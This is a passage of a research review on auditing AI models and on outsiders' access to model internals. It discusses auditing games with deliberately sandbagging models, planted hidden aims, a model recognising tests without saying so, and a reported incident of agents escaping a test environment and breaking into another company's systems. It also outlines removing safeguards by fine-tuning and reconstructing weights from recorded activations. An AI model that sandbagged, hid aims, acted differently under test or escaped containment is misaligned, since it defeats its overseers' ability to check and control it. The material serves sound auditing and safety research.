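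The team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, prompt the models and apply deception probes. It correctly identified one of the two sandbagging models, but missed the other and labelled all three harmless models as sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

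| Method | Access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and prompting | Black-box | Missed a sandbagging model and raised many false alarms |
| Deception probes | Activations | Pointed to one sandbagging model on many tasks, but also raised false alarms |
| Training on a correct answer | Fine-tuning | Restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but sometimes raised harmless models' scores too |

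The team would have reached somewhat better verdicts if it had relied on the probes, but it didn't, because the scores were hard to interpret and it had no good way to check them. People, like agents, can evidently fail to act on good evidence from activations.

Training worked best. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore a sandbagging model's performance on that test. During the game, this method exposed the sandbagging model the team had missed and cleared one of the harmless models. But the team didn't have time to train every model on every test, and it wrongly stopped suspecting the other sandbagging model. Later analysis suggests that further training would probably have caught it.

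Fine-tuning doesn't require the auditor to hold the weights or see any activations, since a developer can run it on its own servers. It is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because a higher score after training may only mean that a harmless model has learned something. That ambiguity hardly matters to a company that mainly wants to know what its model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on the test tasks to remove any sandbagging. Their evidence comes from one team and ten models, including five from an easier trial round, so it is too limited to establish reliable detection rates.

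### When predictions are enough

Liu and Yang's experiments on simulated patients, described earlier, compared white-box and black-box access more cleanly than any of the auditing games, because GPT-6 Astra had the same calculator whether or not it could see the weights. With the calculator, Astra found the planted pattern in every run under both kinds of access, and it raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted pattern.

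Liu and Yang also planted a realistic fault. They trained a network of 209 weights on records that left out some deaths among women farmers over 65, so the network underestimated this group's risk. Astra found the group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. On a network without the fault, it raised one false alarm in six runs, in a run with the weights. A simple script that tried every combination of up to three yes-or-no characteristics, with an optional age limit, also found the group. It took less than a second, though it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. The script had an advantage because Liu and Yang already knew what form the fault took when they wrote the script.

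Black-box testing works well here because the network has few inputs and its output changes smoothly. With 20 inputs there are only 190 pairs that could interact. To test them all, an investigator can set each pair to its four combinations of high and low values and average the predictions over 1,000 random patients:

190 × 4 × 1,000 = 760,000 predictions

In the largest network, with 38,401 weights, each prediction takes about 77,000 FLOP, so the whole test takes about 6 × 10^10 FLOP, which a laptop can do in seconds. The patterns are also easy to detect. For example, the pattern that depends on two high laboratory values affects about a quarter of simulated patients. Because the risk changes gradually, a test on one patient gives information about similar ones.

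Neither condition holds for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and changing one word can completely change the answer. Suppose a hidden behaviour appears on one in a million of the prompts that an auditor might try. The chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 random tests is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

A good auditor chooses prompts deliberately, and the best tools in AuditBench worked by improving the guesses about which prompts to try. But the auditor still needs some idea of where to look, and activations or training data can provide it.

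The number of tests matters even for small networks. Liu and Yang cite a study by Nusrat and Nusrat on radiotherapy planning, in which a language model with no calculator and a limited number of requests did worse than one that could read the weights. They conclude that the budget for computation and queries determines the result. For clinical models of this kind, their findings support O'Neil, since a hospital could run such an audit without the vendor disclosing the weights.

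### Planted and unplanted problems

Researchers had planted the behaviours in most of these targets, which can distort the comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations, so white-box tools may find planted behaviours more easily than ones that emerge gradually from ordinary training. Most of the targets had also learned to resist questioning, which makes black-box methods look worse than they would on a model that had not learned to do so.

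Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe some problems that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The autoencoder's explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they confirmed this by finding such examples in the data. Black-box testing had been enough to notice the problem, but the researchers used the activations to identify a likely cause.

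The autoencoder also detected signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. Anthropic reports these signs on 26% of problems from a popular programming test and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can check directly what the model had recognised, but the signs generally became rarer when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. A black-box auditor could ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model might answer dishonestly or realise only when asked that it had been in a test, but they did not compare the two methods.

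The studies varied different things, so their success rates are not comparable:

| Study | What varied | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Weights, training data, tools and people, all at once | Auditors can find a planted aim through training data; the value of weights remains unclear |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Tools and training data, with the same agent and target | Activations can sometimes reveal a planted aim without training data |
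| Sheshadri and colleagues | Tools, behaviours and training methods, with the same agent | Which tools help this agent find planted behaviours in versions of one model |
| Taylor and colleagues | Black-box methods and probes, then training as well | Training can restore hidden abilities; one team is too few for detection rates |
| Liu and Yang | Weights or predictions only, with the same calculator | Auditors may not need the weights of small, smooth networks with few inputs |

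## How far do open-weight models solve the problem?

Sheshadri and colleagues could build the 56 targets in AuditBench because Meta lets anyone download Llama 3.3 70B. Nobody outside Anthropic could have done the same with Claude. But the strongest open-weight models are now too large for most laboratories to run.

### What a download provides

A laboratory that keeps the files of an open-weight model can run the same model years later, whereas providers of closed models can update or retire them, which is one of the problems Michaelov and colleagues describe. Two laboratories can confirm that they have the same version by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from the files. Researchers can also record every activation, compute gradients, train the model further and publish experiments that others can repeat from the same starting point.

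Bengio and colleagues add that open weights let more people look for flaws, though this doesn't guarantee that anyone will find them. Running a model locally also keeps sensitive data, such as patient records, inside the laboratory.

People who use an open model through a hosting company's API lose some of these advantages, because the company chooses the hardware and the number format. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* warns that hosts may run open models in a degraded form, which would lower the models' scores on tests. Even on a lab's own machines, a compressed format slightly changes the activations, so anyone repeating an experiment needs to know which format the original used.

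### Running a model the size of Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). The files on Hugging Face take up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted on the day of the release. That is small for so many parameters, because K3 stores most of its weights in 4 bits, or half a byte:

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes

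The rest is presumably scaling factors and some weights stored in more precise formats. At two bytes per weight, the model would take up 5.6 terabytes.

A machine with eight H200 chips has 1.13 terabytes of memory (141 gigabytes per chip), which is too little to load K3. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the model barely fits on a machine with eight of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the earlier B200 chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for companies that want to serve many users efficiently, but a researcher with a few prompts can use fewer.

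At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 16 chips cost $768 a day, and the newest chips rent for more. Goodfire's harvest of activations from Kimi K2 Thinking took about 480 chip-hours. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, compared with 32 billion for K2 Thinking, so harvesting from the same number of tokens would take about 1,560 chip-hours, or some $3,100. Many university groups could pay that. They would probably find it harder to get 16 connected chips at the same time, and an engineer who can make research code run across them.

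K3's design also causes problems for existing tools. An ordinary residual stream is a plain sum, but in K3 each layer's input is a weighted average:

input = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_k r_k

Here r₁ to r_k are up to nine stored vectors, most of them from earlier groups of layers, and the model calculates new weights w for each token. A researcher who wants to split the final state into the contributions of individual layers must therefore record these weights too. But vLLM computes the average in a single fused operation to save time, so recording the intermediate values may require rewriting that part of vLLM.

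In addition, 69 of K3's 93 layers replace ordinary attention with a mechanism that keeps a running summary of the text. These layers have no standard attention pattern, which would show how much each token draws on each earlier one. Methods that hold attention patterns fixed, such as the attribution graphs described earlier, would need changes to work on K3.

### The gap to the best closed models

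How far open models trail closed ones depends on the measure. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025.

The lag is longer on cybersecurity tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a lag of six to seven months for Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on those tasks. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

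In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's new model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

*how far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the same factor applies to Epoch's estimate of four months, the gap is nearly eight months.

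The delay in much of the research is far longer than eight months. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model each one studied. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Much better models were available to download by then. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure kept researchers from using them. Some researchers will also have picked a small model because their question didn't need a larger one.

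A group with enough hardware can now do much better than this. Krywko reported that K3 generally scored above Claude Opus 4.8 in Moonshot's own tests. K3 is therefore probably more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic audited with natural language autoencoders. Outsiders no longer need Anthropic's permission to study a model that capable.

### Training data and checkpoints

K3, like most open-weight models, comes without its training data. NVIDIA's page about the model lists the data's size, collection and labelling as undisclosed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

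The lack of training data is a serious gap for interpretability, because training data helped investigators more clearly than activations did in the auditing games. Someone who found K3 answering in the wrong language might suspect a cause from its activations but could not check the training data, which Anthropic could do with Claude Opus 4.6.

Fully open models make such checks possible, at a smaller scale. EleutherAI released the Pythia suite in 2023 for this kind of research. Its models have up to 12 billion parameters. Each comes with its training data in the original order and 154 checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training). Olmo 3 also provides training data and checkpoints, for models with up to 32 billion parameters.

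With checkpoints, a researcher can train a probe on each saved version to find out when the model began to represent, say, whether a noun is plural, and then look up what it was reading at the time. They can also restart training from a checkpoint without certain documents and see whether the model still learns the same thing. By the training formula used earlier, a billion tokens of further training for the largest Pythia model would take:

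6 × 12 × 10^9 × 10^9 = 7.2 × 10^19 FLOP

This is about 50 hours on the chip assumed earlier, or $100.

Even if Moonshot published checkpoints for K3, they would be less useful, because 154 copies of a 1.56-terabyte model would take up 240 terabytes. Models between these sizes may be more practical. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open-source model with 375 billion parameters that ranked first or second among open-weight models on most agentic and coding benchmarks when it came out. The usefulness of such models for studying training will depend on what their developers release alongside the weights.

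### Do findings carry over to closed models?

Several methods that researchers first tried on open models have also worked on closed ones, such as SAEs, which were applied to Pythia before GPT-4. It is less clear whether findings about open models also hold for closed models. Suppose patching shows that Llama retrieves a landmark's city in its middle layers. Testing whether Claude does the same requires repeating the experiment on Claude, which only Anthropic can do. Direct comparisons are scarce, so most of the evidence is indirect.

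Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to use open models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, which implies that the models share some flaws. The jailbreak experiments described earlier are consistent with this, though the same weakness can have different internal causes in different models.

There is also evidence that findings can fail to carry over between open models. In 2025, Goodfire trained two SAEs on DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and used them to steer the model. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two surprises that the company had not seen in models without reasoning training.

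Steering usually works from the first token of a model's response. Steering R1 failed at the start of its chain of thought and worked only after the model had written something like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay". Goodfire suspects that such openings were so common in training that R1 treats them as part of the prompt.

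Goodfire was also surprised by what happened when it steered R1 too strongly. Steering a model too strongly normally makes its text incoherent, but with some directions R1 first went back to its normal behaviour, and became incoherent only when Goodfire steered even more strongly. Goodfire had not studied either effect systematically. Still, a researcher who assumed that R1 would respond like an ordinary chat model would have concluded that some directions had no effect, when the steering had actually started too early or been too strong.

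Outsiders who don't have a closed model's weights can at least repeat an experiment on open-weight models from several developers. A result that holds in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Kimi is more likely to hold in Claude than one tested only in Llama. But these experiments wouldn't reveal the effects of a training method that only Anthropic uses.

### Sending the experiment to a shared model

A researcher who can't afford 16 chips may need them for only a few seconds. On an ordinary computing cluster, each user reserves machines and loads their own copy of the model. On a machine with four H100 chips, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took about six seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B and a third of a second to run a patching experiment on 32 sentences.

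The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service developed by Northeastern University, keeps large models loaded so that many people can share them. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free extension of the programming library PyTorch. In one example, they give Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and change three neurons in layer 16:

1. The researcher writes a few lines of Python that set the three neurons to 10 at the last token and save the model's output. At this point nothing runs. NNsight only records the operations.
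2. NNsight turns them into an intervention graph, a list of operations with links to the places where they connect to the model. One link reads the neurons' values and another writes the new values back.
3. The researcher's computer sends the graph to NDIF, which already has the model in memory.
4. The server runs the prompt through the model. When it reaches layer 16, it replaces the three values and then continues with the later layers.
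5. NDIF returns only what the researcher asked to save, in this case the scores for the next token. The highest score is now for "lie".

The graph must not contain loops. For example, using a value from layer 20 to change layer 16 takes two runs, because layer 20 depends on layer 16.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a reserved machine, using models of up to 66 billion parameters. Loading time on the reserved machine grew almost in proportion to model size, while NDIF users had almost no wait because the model was already loaded. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was faster for models of about 3 billion parameters or more.

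They also tested Petals, a system that spreads a model across many users' computers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text processing, but NDIF was much faster at patching. Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer, wait for the change and then receive them back. For a 1,000-token prompt in a model with vectors as wide as K3's, one layer's activations take up:

1,000 × 7,168 × 2 bytes ≈ 14 MB

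The test network carried about 60 megabytes a second, so transferring one layer's activations would take a quarter of a second in each direction. Collecting the activations from 93 layers would take 22 seconds. NDIF can instead do the calculation on the server and return a single number.

Sharing a model safely requires some restrictions. NDIF accepts only operations on an approved list and doesn't let users change the weights directly, though they can simulate such a change within their own experiment. Anthropic's internal system Garçon lets researchers run any code, so each needs a separate copy of the model.

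The approach suits small experiments better than large-scale collection of activations. Sending 43 terabytes of activations, the uncompressed size of Goodfire's recording from Kimi K2 Thinking, would take more than eight days over the test network. NNsight can also run training on the server, which avoids the transfer, but a long SAE run would compete with other users' experiments for the server.

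NDIF runs on H200 and A40 chips in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. It is free for research and teaching, but users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Others can run NNsight on their own hardware. A web application called Workbench lets users run some experiments without programming.

Users can only study the models that NDIF hosts. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say the service splits Llama 3.1 405B across several chips. At two bytes per weight, that model's weights take up 810 gigabytes, which would fit on one machine with eight H200 chips, whereas K3 would need two such machines. The service also can't offer Claude or GPT, because it doesn't have their weights.

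### Publishing finished tools

Groups can also share the results of expensive computation. Anyone can download the Gemma Scope SAEs, which would cost about $80,000 in chip time to retrain, by the earlier estimate. Neuronpedia, a free website, lets people look up directions from published SAEs and read the texts that activate them. It also offers natural language autoencoders for some open models, so visitors can read explanations of activations without training or running anything.

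Few independent researchers can run a model as large as R1, so Goodfire published a database of the texts that most strongly activate each direction. A student with a laptop can search the database for directions related to backtracking, where the model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Testing whether such a direction affects R1's answers still requires running R1.

Researchers tend to choose models that already have finished tools. A doctoral student can start work on Gemma 2 immediately, but might spend months collecting activations and training SAEs before starting a project on a newer model. Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, which Gemma Scope covers. The full suites described earlier cover models of up to 35 billion parameters, an eightieth of K3's size. They also take time to produce. Gemma Scope 2 appeared about nine months after the Gemma 3 models, when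 stronger open models were already available.

When many groups use the same model and SAEs, their results are easier to compare. However, a fault in a popular SAE can affect every study that uses it, and researchers may mistake a peculiarity of Gemma for a general fact about language models. Counting the papers on each model before and after its tools appeared would show how strongly the available tools influence which models researchers study.

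### The misuse objection

The main argument against open weights is that anyone can download them, including people who want to break into computer networks or build weapons. The developer of a closed model can block a user or correct a fault for everyone at once, but nobody can recall weights after they are published. Hugging Face can take down a model's page, which may stop casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that determined ones can find or keep copies elsewhere.

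Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, for instance by training it on harmful examples until it stops refusing harmful requests. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that research access may help people exploit a model's weaknesses.

One reply is to judge each release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. By this standard, another model no stronger than K3 adds little. Bengio and colleagues say that the added risk is hard to estimate and that many small increases can add up to a large one. In cybersecurity, open models are only a few months behind closed ones, so a series of releases that each look acceptable could soon make today's most dangerous abilities available to everyone. According to Mozilla, US policymakers debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

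Developers can also make a release safer. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful material out of the training data can be ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, although it may also remove useful abilities. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it for harmful purposes and reported that none reached the company's high-risk thresholds. It is still uncertain how well such measures work against real attackers.

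Filtering training data to make an open model safer may also make it a worse stand-in for closed models. Researchers can't use a model that never learned about dangerous pathogens to learn how a closed model represents that knowledge, or what happens inside the closed model when it refuses to share it.

Researchers can study many interpretability questions in models too weak to do serious harm, and Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of open weights may outweigh the risks for such models. Researchers who need the strongest models may not need their own copy of the weights. NDIF's users already read and change activations in models that stay on someone else's server.

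## Can outsiders study closed models without receiving the weights?

Researchers who use NDIF never download the models they study. A company could let outsiders study a closed model the same way, on its own servers. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* described this idea in early 2022 and called it "structured access", which lets people use and study a model under rules that prevent leaks and misuse.

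Shevlane's main example was GPT-3. OpenAI kept the weights, and researchers sent text to the model through an API. OpenAI could forbid certain uses, such as targeted political advertising, and cut off anyone who broke the rules. If the model caused serious harm, the company could restrict or end access.

Shevlane wanted researchers to be able to do much more than send text to a model and receive text back. Medical researchers can already send code to a protected health dataset and receive only the results, and Shevlane asked whether interpretability researchers could study a model the same way, without seeing its weights. Shevlane also suggested offering checkpoints from earlier in training and special logins that give researchers more access than ordinary customers get. OpenAI was moving in this direction at the time and had added fine-tuning to GPT-3's API, but its API has since become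 more restrictive, as described earlier.

### How much access is enough?

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) tried to identify "minimally sufficient access", the least access a researcher needs for a particular kind of work. They sorted 66 AI safety papers by the access each one used and interviewed 12 researchers.

Evaluations mostly needed only the ability to send many prompts. Work on making models robust to attacks relied on fine-tuning and gradients. Interpretability needed the most access, because researchers had to read and change a model's internals. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Fourteen studied models built by the authors' own organisations, nine studied open models and two studied both.

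Academics and company staff also worked on different models. Company staff studied their own organisation's models in 26 of 37 papers, while academics did so in one of 18. The search started from the publications of five AI organisations, so it probably overstates the companies' share of the field.

Seven interviewees, all academics, said access often determined which projects they took on. One recalled that their laboratory had passed over entire projects for this reason. This is more direct evidence that access affects what researchers try than the histories of individual methods provide, but it comes from a few people's accounts of their own choices.

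Bucknall and Trager thought that a lack of access to the largest models was not yet holding interpretability researchers back, because their methods were too immature and expensive to use on models that large. That has changed now that Anthropic and OpenAI have applied SAEs to their commercial models.

The interviewees disagreed about whether an API could ever support interpretability. One said that researchers currently need "everything". Another thought researchers could use experiments like the Space Needle one to map where a model stores a fact without seeing any of the numbers involved. A third objected that even this would reveal how many components the model has and how large they are.

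Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a "research API" with output probabilities, flexible fine-tuning, stable versions, families of related models and more information about training. They considered access to internals too sensitive and the methods too new, so they left it out, and their API would not have allowed probing, steering or patching.

### Five ways to give access

Companies have several options between an ordinary API and handing over the weights:

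| What the company offers | Methods it allows | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Comparing the model's confidence in different answers | Everything that needs activations |
| Fine-tuning | Looking for hidden abilities, planting behaviours for auditing games | Everything that needs activations |
| Residual-stream vectors at one layer | Probing, steering, patching at that layer | Gradients, circuit discovery |
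| Running the researcher's code beside the model | Almost any method, including dictionary learning | Internal documents, talking to staff |
| Visits to a secure site | Any method, in principle | Time, and access for people far away |

Even output probabilities can reveal something about the weights. A model may produce 100,000 scores at each step, but it calculates them all from a final vector of only n numbers, where n is the model's width. Someone who collects slightly more than n complete sets of scores can therefore work out n. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, wrote that researchers had used such scores to identify a model's last layer, but knew of no work that had identified deeper layers. A company can make this harder by returning probabilities only for a few tokens that the researcher names.

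A company can let outsiders fine-tune its model without giving them the weights by running the training itself and keeping the altered copy on its servers. Outsiders could then train a hidden behaviour into a closed model and test whether others can find it, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with Llama.

An interface for a single layer would be fairly simple. The researcher would send a text and specify some tokens, and the server would return the residual stream at those tokens. The researcher could also send a vector for the server to add to the residual stream as the model generates text. Even for a model as wide as Kimi K2 Thinking, one vector from each of 10,000 labelled statements takes only about 143 megabytes.

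Access to one hidden layer may be enough for some audits. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to detect lies in the replies of four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They began with only the text of the replies, then added word probabilities, then hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. The first hidden layer was crucial. More examples and larger detectors helped modestly. Extra layers did not always help with kinds of lies absent from training.

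In another test, the detector had to detect when a developer passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Deeper access was decisive here, and access to the layers closest to the input helped most. The models in that test were small classifiers, so the most useful layers may differ in a language model. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors who can't get deeper access could sometimes ask for more queries or computing power instead.

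Gradients and circuits need more than one layer, so the researcher's code has to run next to the model. NNsight has shown that this works for open models. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a version proposed by OpenMined, a community that develops privacy software:

1. The company provides a mock version of its system, with mock data.
2. The researcher writes and tests the code on the mock version, then submits it.
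3. The company runs the code on the real system.
4. The researcher downloads the results.

An open-weight model could serve as the mock. A researcher could debug an experiment on Qwen and submit it only once it works, provided the company's software gives the layers the same names. The company may also need to disclose less than people expect. Bucknall and Trager point out that someone can train a probe without seeing the activations, or switch off a component without knowing its original value.

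A site visit suits work that also involves internal documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "clean room" for a physically or logically isolated digital environment where people can analyse sensitive information with less risk of exposing it. A visitor can also ask the engineers questions, which may save days of guessing. But few doctoral students could spend months at a company's office.

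### Exporting activations in bulk

Letting researchers download activations and train SAEs on their own computers is a poor option for a company that wants to protect its weights, because the activations can take up far more space than the weights. Goodfire's recording from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking contains 3 billion vectors of 7,168 numbers each and takes up 43 terabytes before compression, while a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up 1 terabyte. If the company let at most 10 gigabytes a day leave its servers, a thief would need 100 days to copy the weights, but a researcher would need almost 12 years to download the activations. Raising the limit enough to make the download practical would let a thief copy the weights in less than a fortieth of the time the researcher needs.

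Recording fewer activations and training on them repeatedly, as Koriagin and colleagues did, shortens the export. But at this width, their sets of 20 million and 160 million activations would still take 29 and 230 days to export.

It makes more sense to train the SAE where the activations are. An SAE with 131,072 directions for this model has:

2 × 7,168 × 131,072 ≈ 1.9 billion parameters

At two bytes per parameter, the finished sparse autoencoder takes up 3.8 gigabytes, so it could be transferred off the developer's servers within a day. The activations it was trained on, which are more than 11,000 times as large, never have to leave those servers.

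The computing would cost the company little. Goodfire's recording took about 480 chip-hours, and by the formula used earlier, training this SAE on 3 billion tokens would take about 24 more. At $2 per chip-hour, the total is about $1,000. Tuning and failed runs would add to that, but the software and the staff to supervise it would probably cost far more.

The size limit doesn't make the export safe by itself, because someone could submit code that packs weights into a file labeled as an SAE. One such file could hold about 0.4% of the trillion weights, so stealing all of them would take about 270 files. The company could prevent this by using its own training program and letting the researcher choose only the settings and the text. It could also keep the SAE on its servers and let researchers run it there.

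### Theft and trade secrets

Some companies have tried giving the weights to a limited group. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use this as their example of accidental exposure in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, which drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts.

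Keeping the weights on the company's servers prevents this kind of leak, but Bucknall and Trager warn that anyone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately reconstruct the weights without much difficulty. The reason is simple algebra. Suppose one component multiplies its input x by a square matrix W:

y = W x

Someone who records n different inputs and the matching outputs, where n is the width, can put them side by side in two matrices X and Y and calculate:

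W = Y X⁻¹

This method works as long as no input is a linear combination of the others. For a width of 7,168, the recordings take up about 205 megabytes, though a thief would want somewhat more to compensate for rounding errors. A daily limit of 10 gigabytes would not prevent this.

Which activations a company reveals therefore matters as much as how much data it reveals. Revealing the residual stream at one middle layer is much safer than revealing both the input and output of a single matrix, because many attention and feed-forward blocks lie between the text and the residual stream vector. A thief could still use these vectors to help train an imitation. A company should also avoid returning the final layer's vectors along with all the output scores, because someone with both could calculate the unembedding matrix.

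Hurel and colleagues rated the security risks of different kinds of access. The table shows some of their ratings:

| Access | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and seeing outputs | Medium | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | Medium |

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. The table also groups reading activations and reading weights as one kind of access, although a researcher who sees one layer's vectors poses a much smaller threat than one who can copy the model. A company that followed the table might refuse to share one layer's activations because of the danger of sharing the weights.

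The defences Hurel and colleagues propose include secure hardware, environments that nothing can leave, logs of each session, staff vetting and logins that expire automatically. Most of these would also suit interpretability research. A possible exception is their recommendation that contracts ban "distillation-style" logging of data during an evaluation. Recording activations from billions of tokens could look very similar to this, so a contract would have to explicitly allow researchers to do it inside the secure environment.

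Trade secrets are harder to protect, since almost any work on internals reveals something about the architecture. Bucknall and Trager propose giving many researchers shallower access and reserving the most sensitive access for trusted researchers who sign confidentiality agreements, though someone then has to decide who counts as trusted.

### Who chooses the researchers?

In a 2024 survey supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen examined six developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. Four ran programmes that gave researchers cheaper or free API access, but none offered the deeper access to internals that interpretability requires.

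The companies controlled nearly all of these programmes. Each could ask applicants for their research plans, favour topics that suited the company and turn down work that might embarrass it. A group led by Shayne Longpre had the strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants. Anthropic donated API credits to a US government programme for researchers, but the credits were not for research on model safety. When researchers tested whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material, the company closed several of their accounts without a refund.

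Shevlane, Bucknall and Trager, and Harrington and Vermeulen all suggest that a neutral body could help. One version is a review board that assesses proposals and advises the company, which still makes the final decision. Such a board may speed up good applications, but it doesn't help a critic the company wants to keep out.

Harrington and Vermeulen therefore also consider a legal right to access, modelled on the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data from very large online platforms. A platform can refuse only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. A similar law for AI would need a narrower confidentiality exception, since companies regard almost everything inside their models as confidential.

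Bucknall and Trager warn that a neutral body has risks too, since it might break competition law or give the leading companies even more power. It would also need staff who understand interpretability well enough to judge whether a request for one layer is reasonable, and many such people work for the companies concerned.

Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that researchers who receive secret information may also be unable to publish results that depend on it. A company can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand which facts are secret, such as the model's width and number of layers, and letting researchers publish the rest. A paper could then report that a probe at a middle layer detects deception, but omit the layer's number. Other researchers would still find it hard to check the result unless they could run the same code on the same version of the model.

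Outside researchers would also have to trust the company to run their code on the right model. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that a research API might provide a slightly different version of the model from the one the public uses. Researchers could partly check this by sending the same prompts to both, though two models that give similar answers can still work differently inside.

### What outsiders can get in 2026

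Government institutes have gained more access since the Mozilla-supported survey. In 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, struggled to test models before their release, despite the companies' promises. Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, but that number doesn't show how many assessments used activations or weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has voluntary testing agreements with developers, and its work has focused on national security since 2025.

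Other researchers can now use NDIF, which was still a proposal when Harrington and Vermeulen listed it as a possible solution, but it works only with open models. In early 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted security researchers models that refuse fewer requests. The program covers only cybersecurity and doesn't give users access to the models' internals. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model with an API for internal states, though companies may grant deeper access under private agreements.

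Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to closed models. Companies decide case by case, and they and evaluators use the same terms for different levels of access.

A recent inquiry at OpenAI shows how narrow outsiders' access can be even during a site visit. It followed an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers conducted the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because the law covers only a narrow class of "critical safety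 incidents".

European rules are more demanding. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a safety and security chapter written by independent experts. The Commission says this chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Following the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show compliance with the EU's AI Act another way.

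Companies that sign the code commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as Hurel and colleagues quote it. Where appropriate, this includes access to internal components of the model and to versions without safety measures. But the code doesn't define what access is appropriate, so a company and an evaluator can both cite it and still disagree about whether the evaluator needs access to activations.

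According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can also avoid using external evaluators if they can show that the model is "similarly safe" to another that has already complied, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. Qualified evaluators may be hard to find for interpretability, since so few outsiders have had the chance to practise on frontier models.

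The European Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand access to a model or even order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This power doesn't give universities the right to run experiments.

### Audits and new methods need different access

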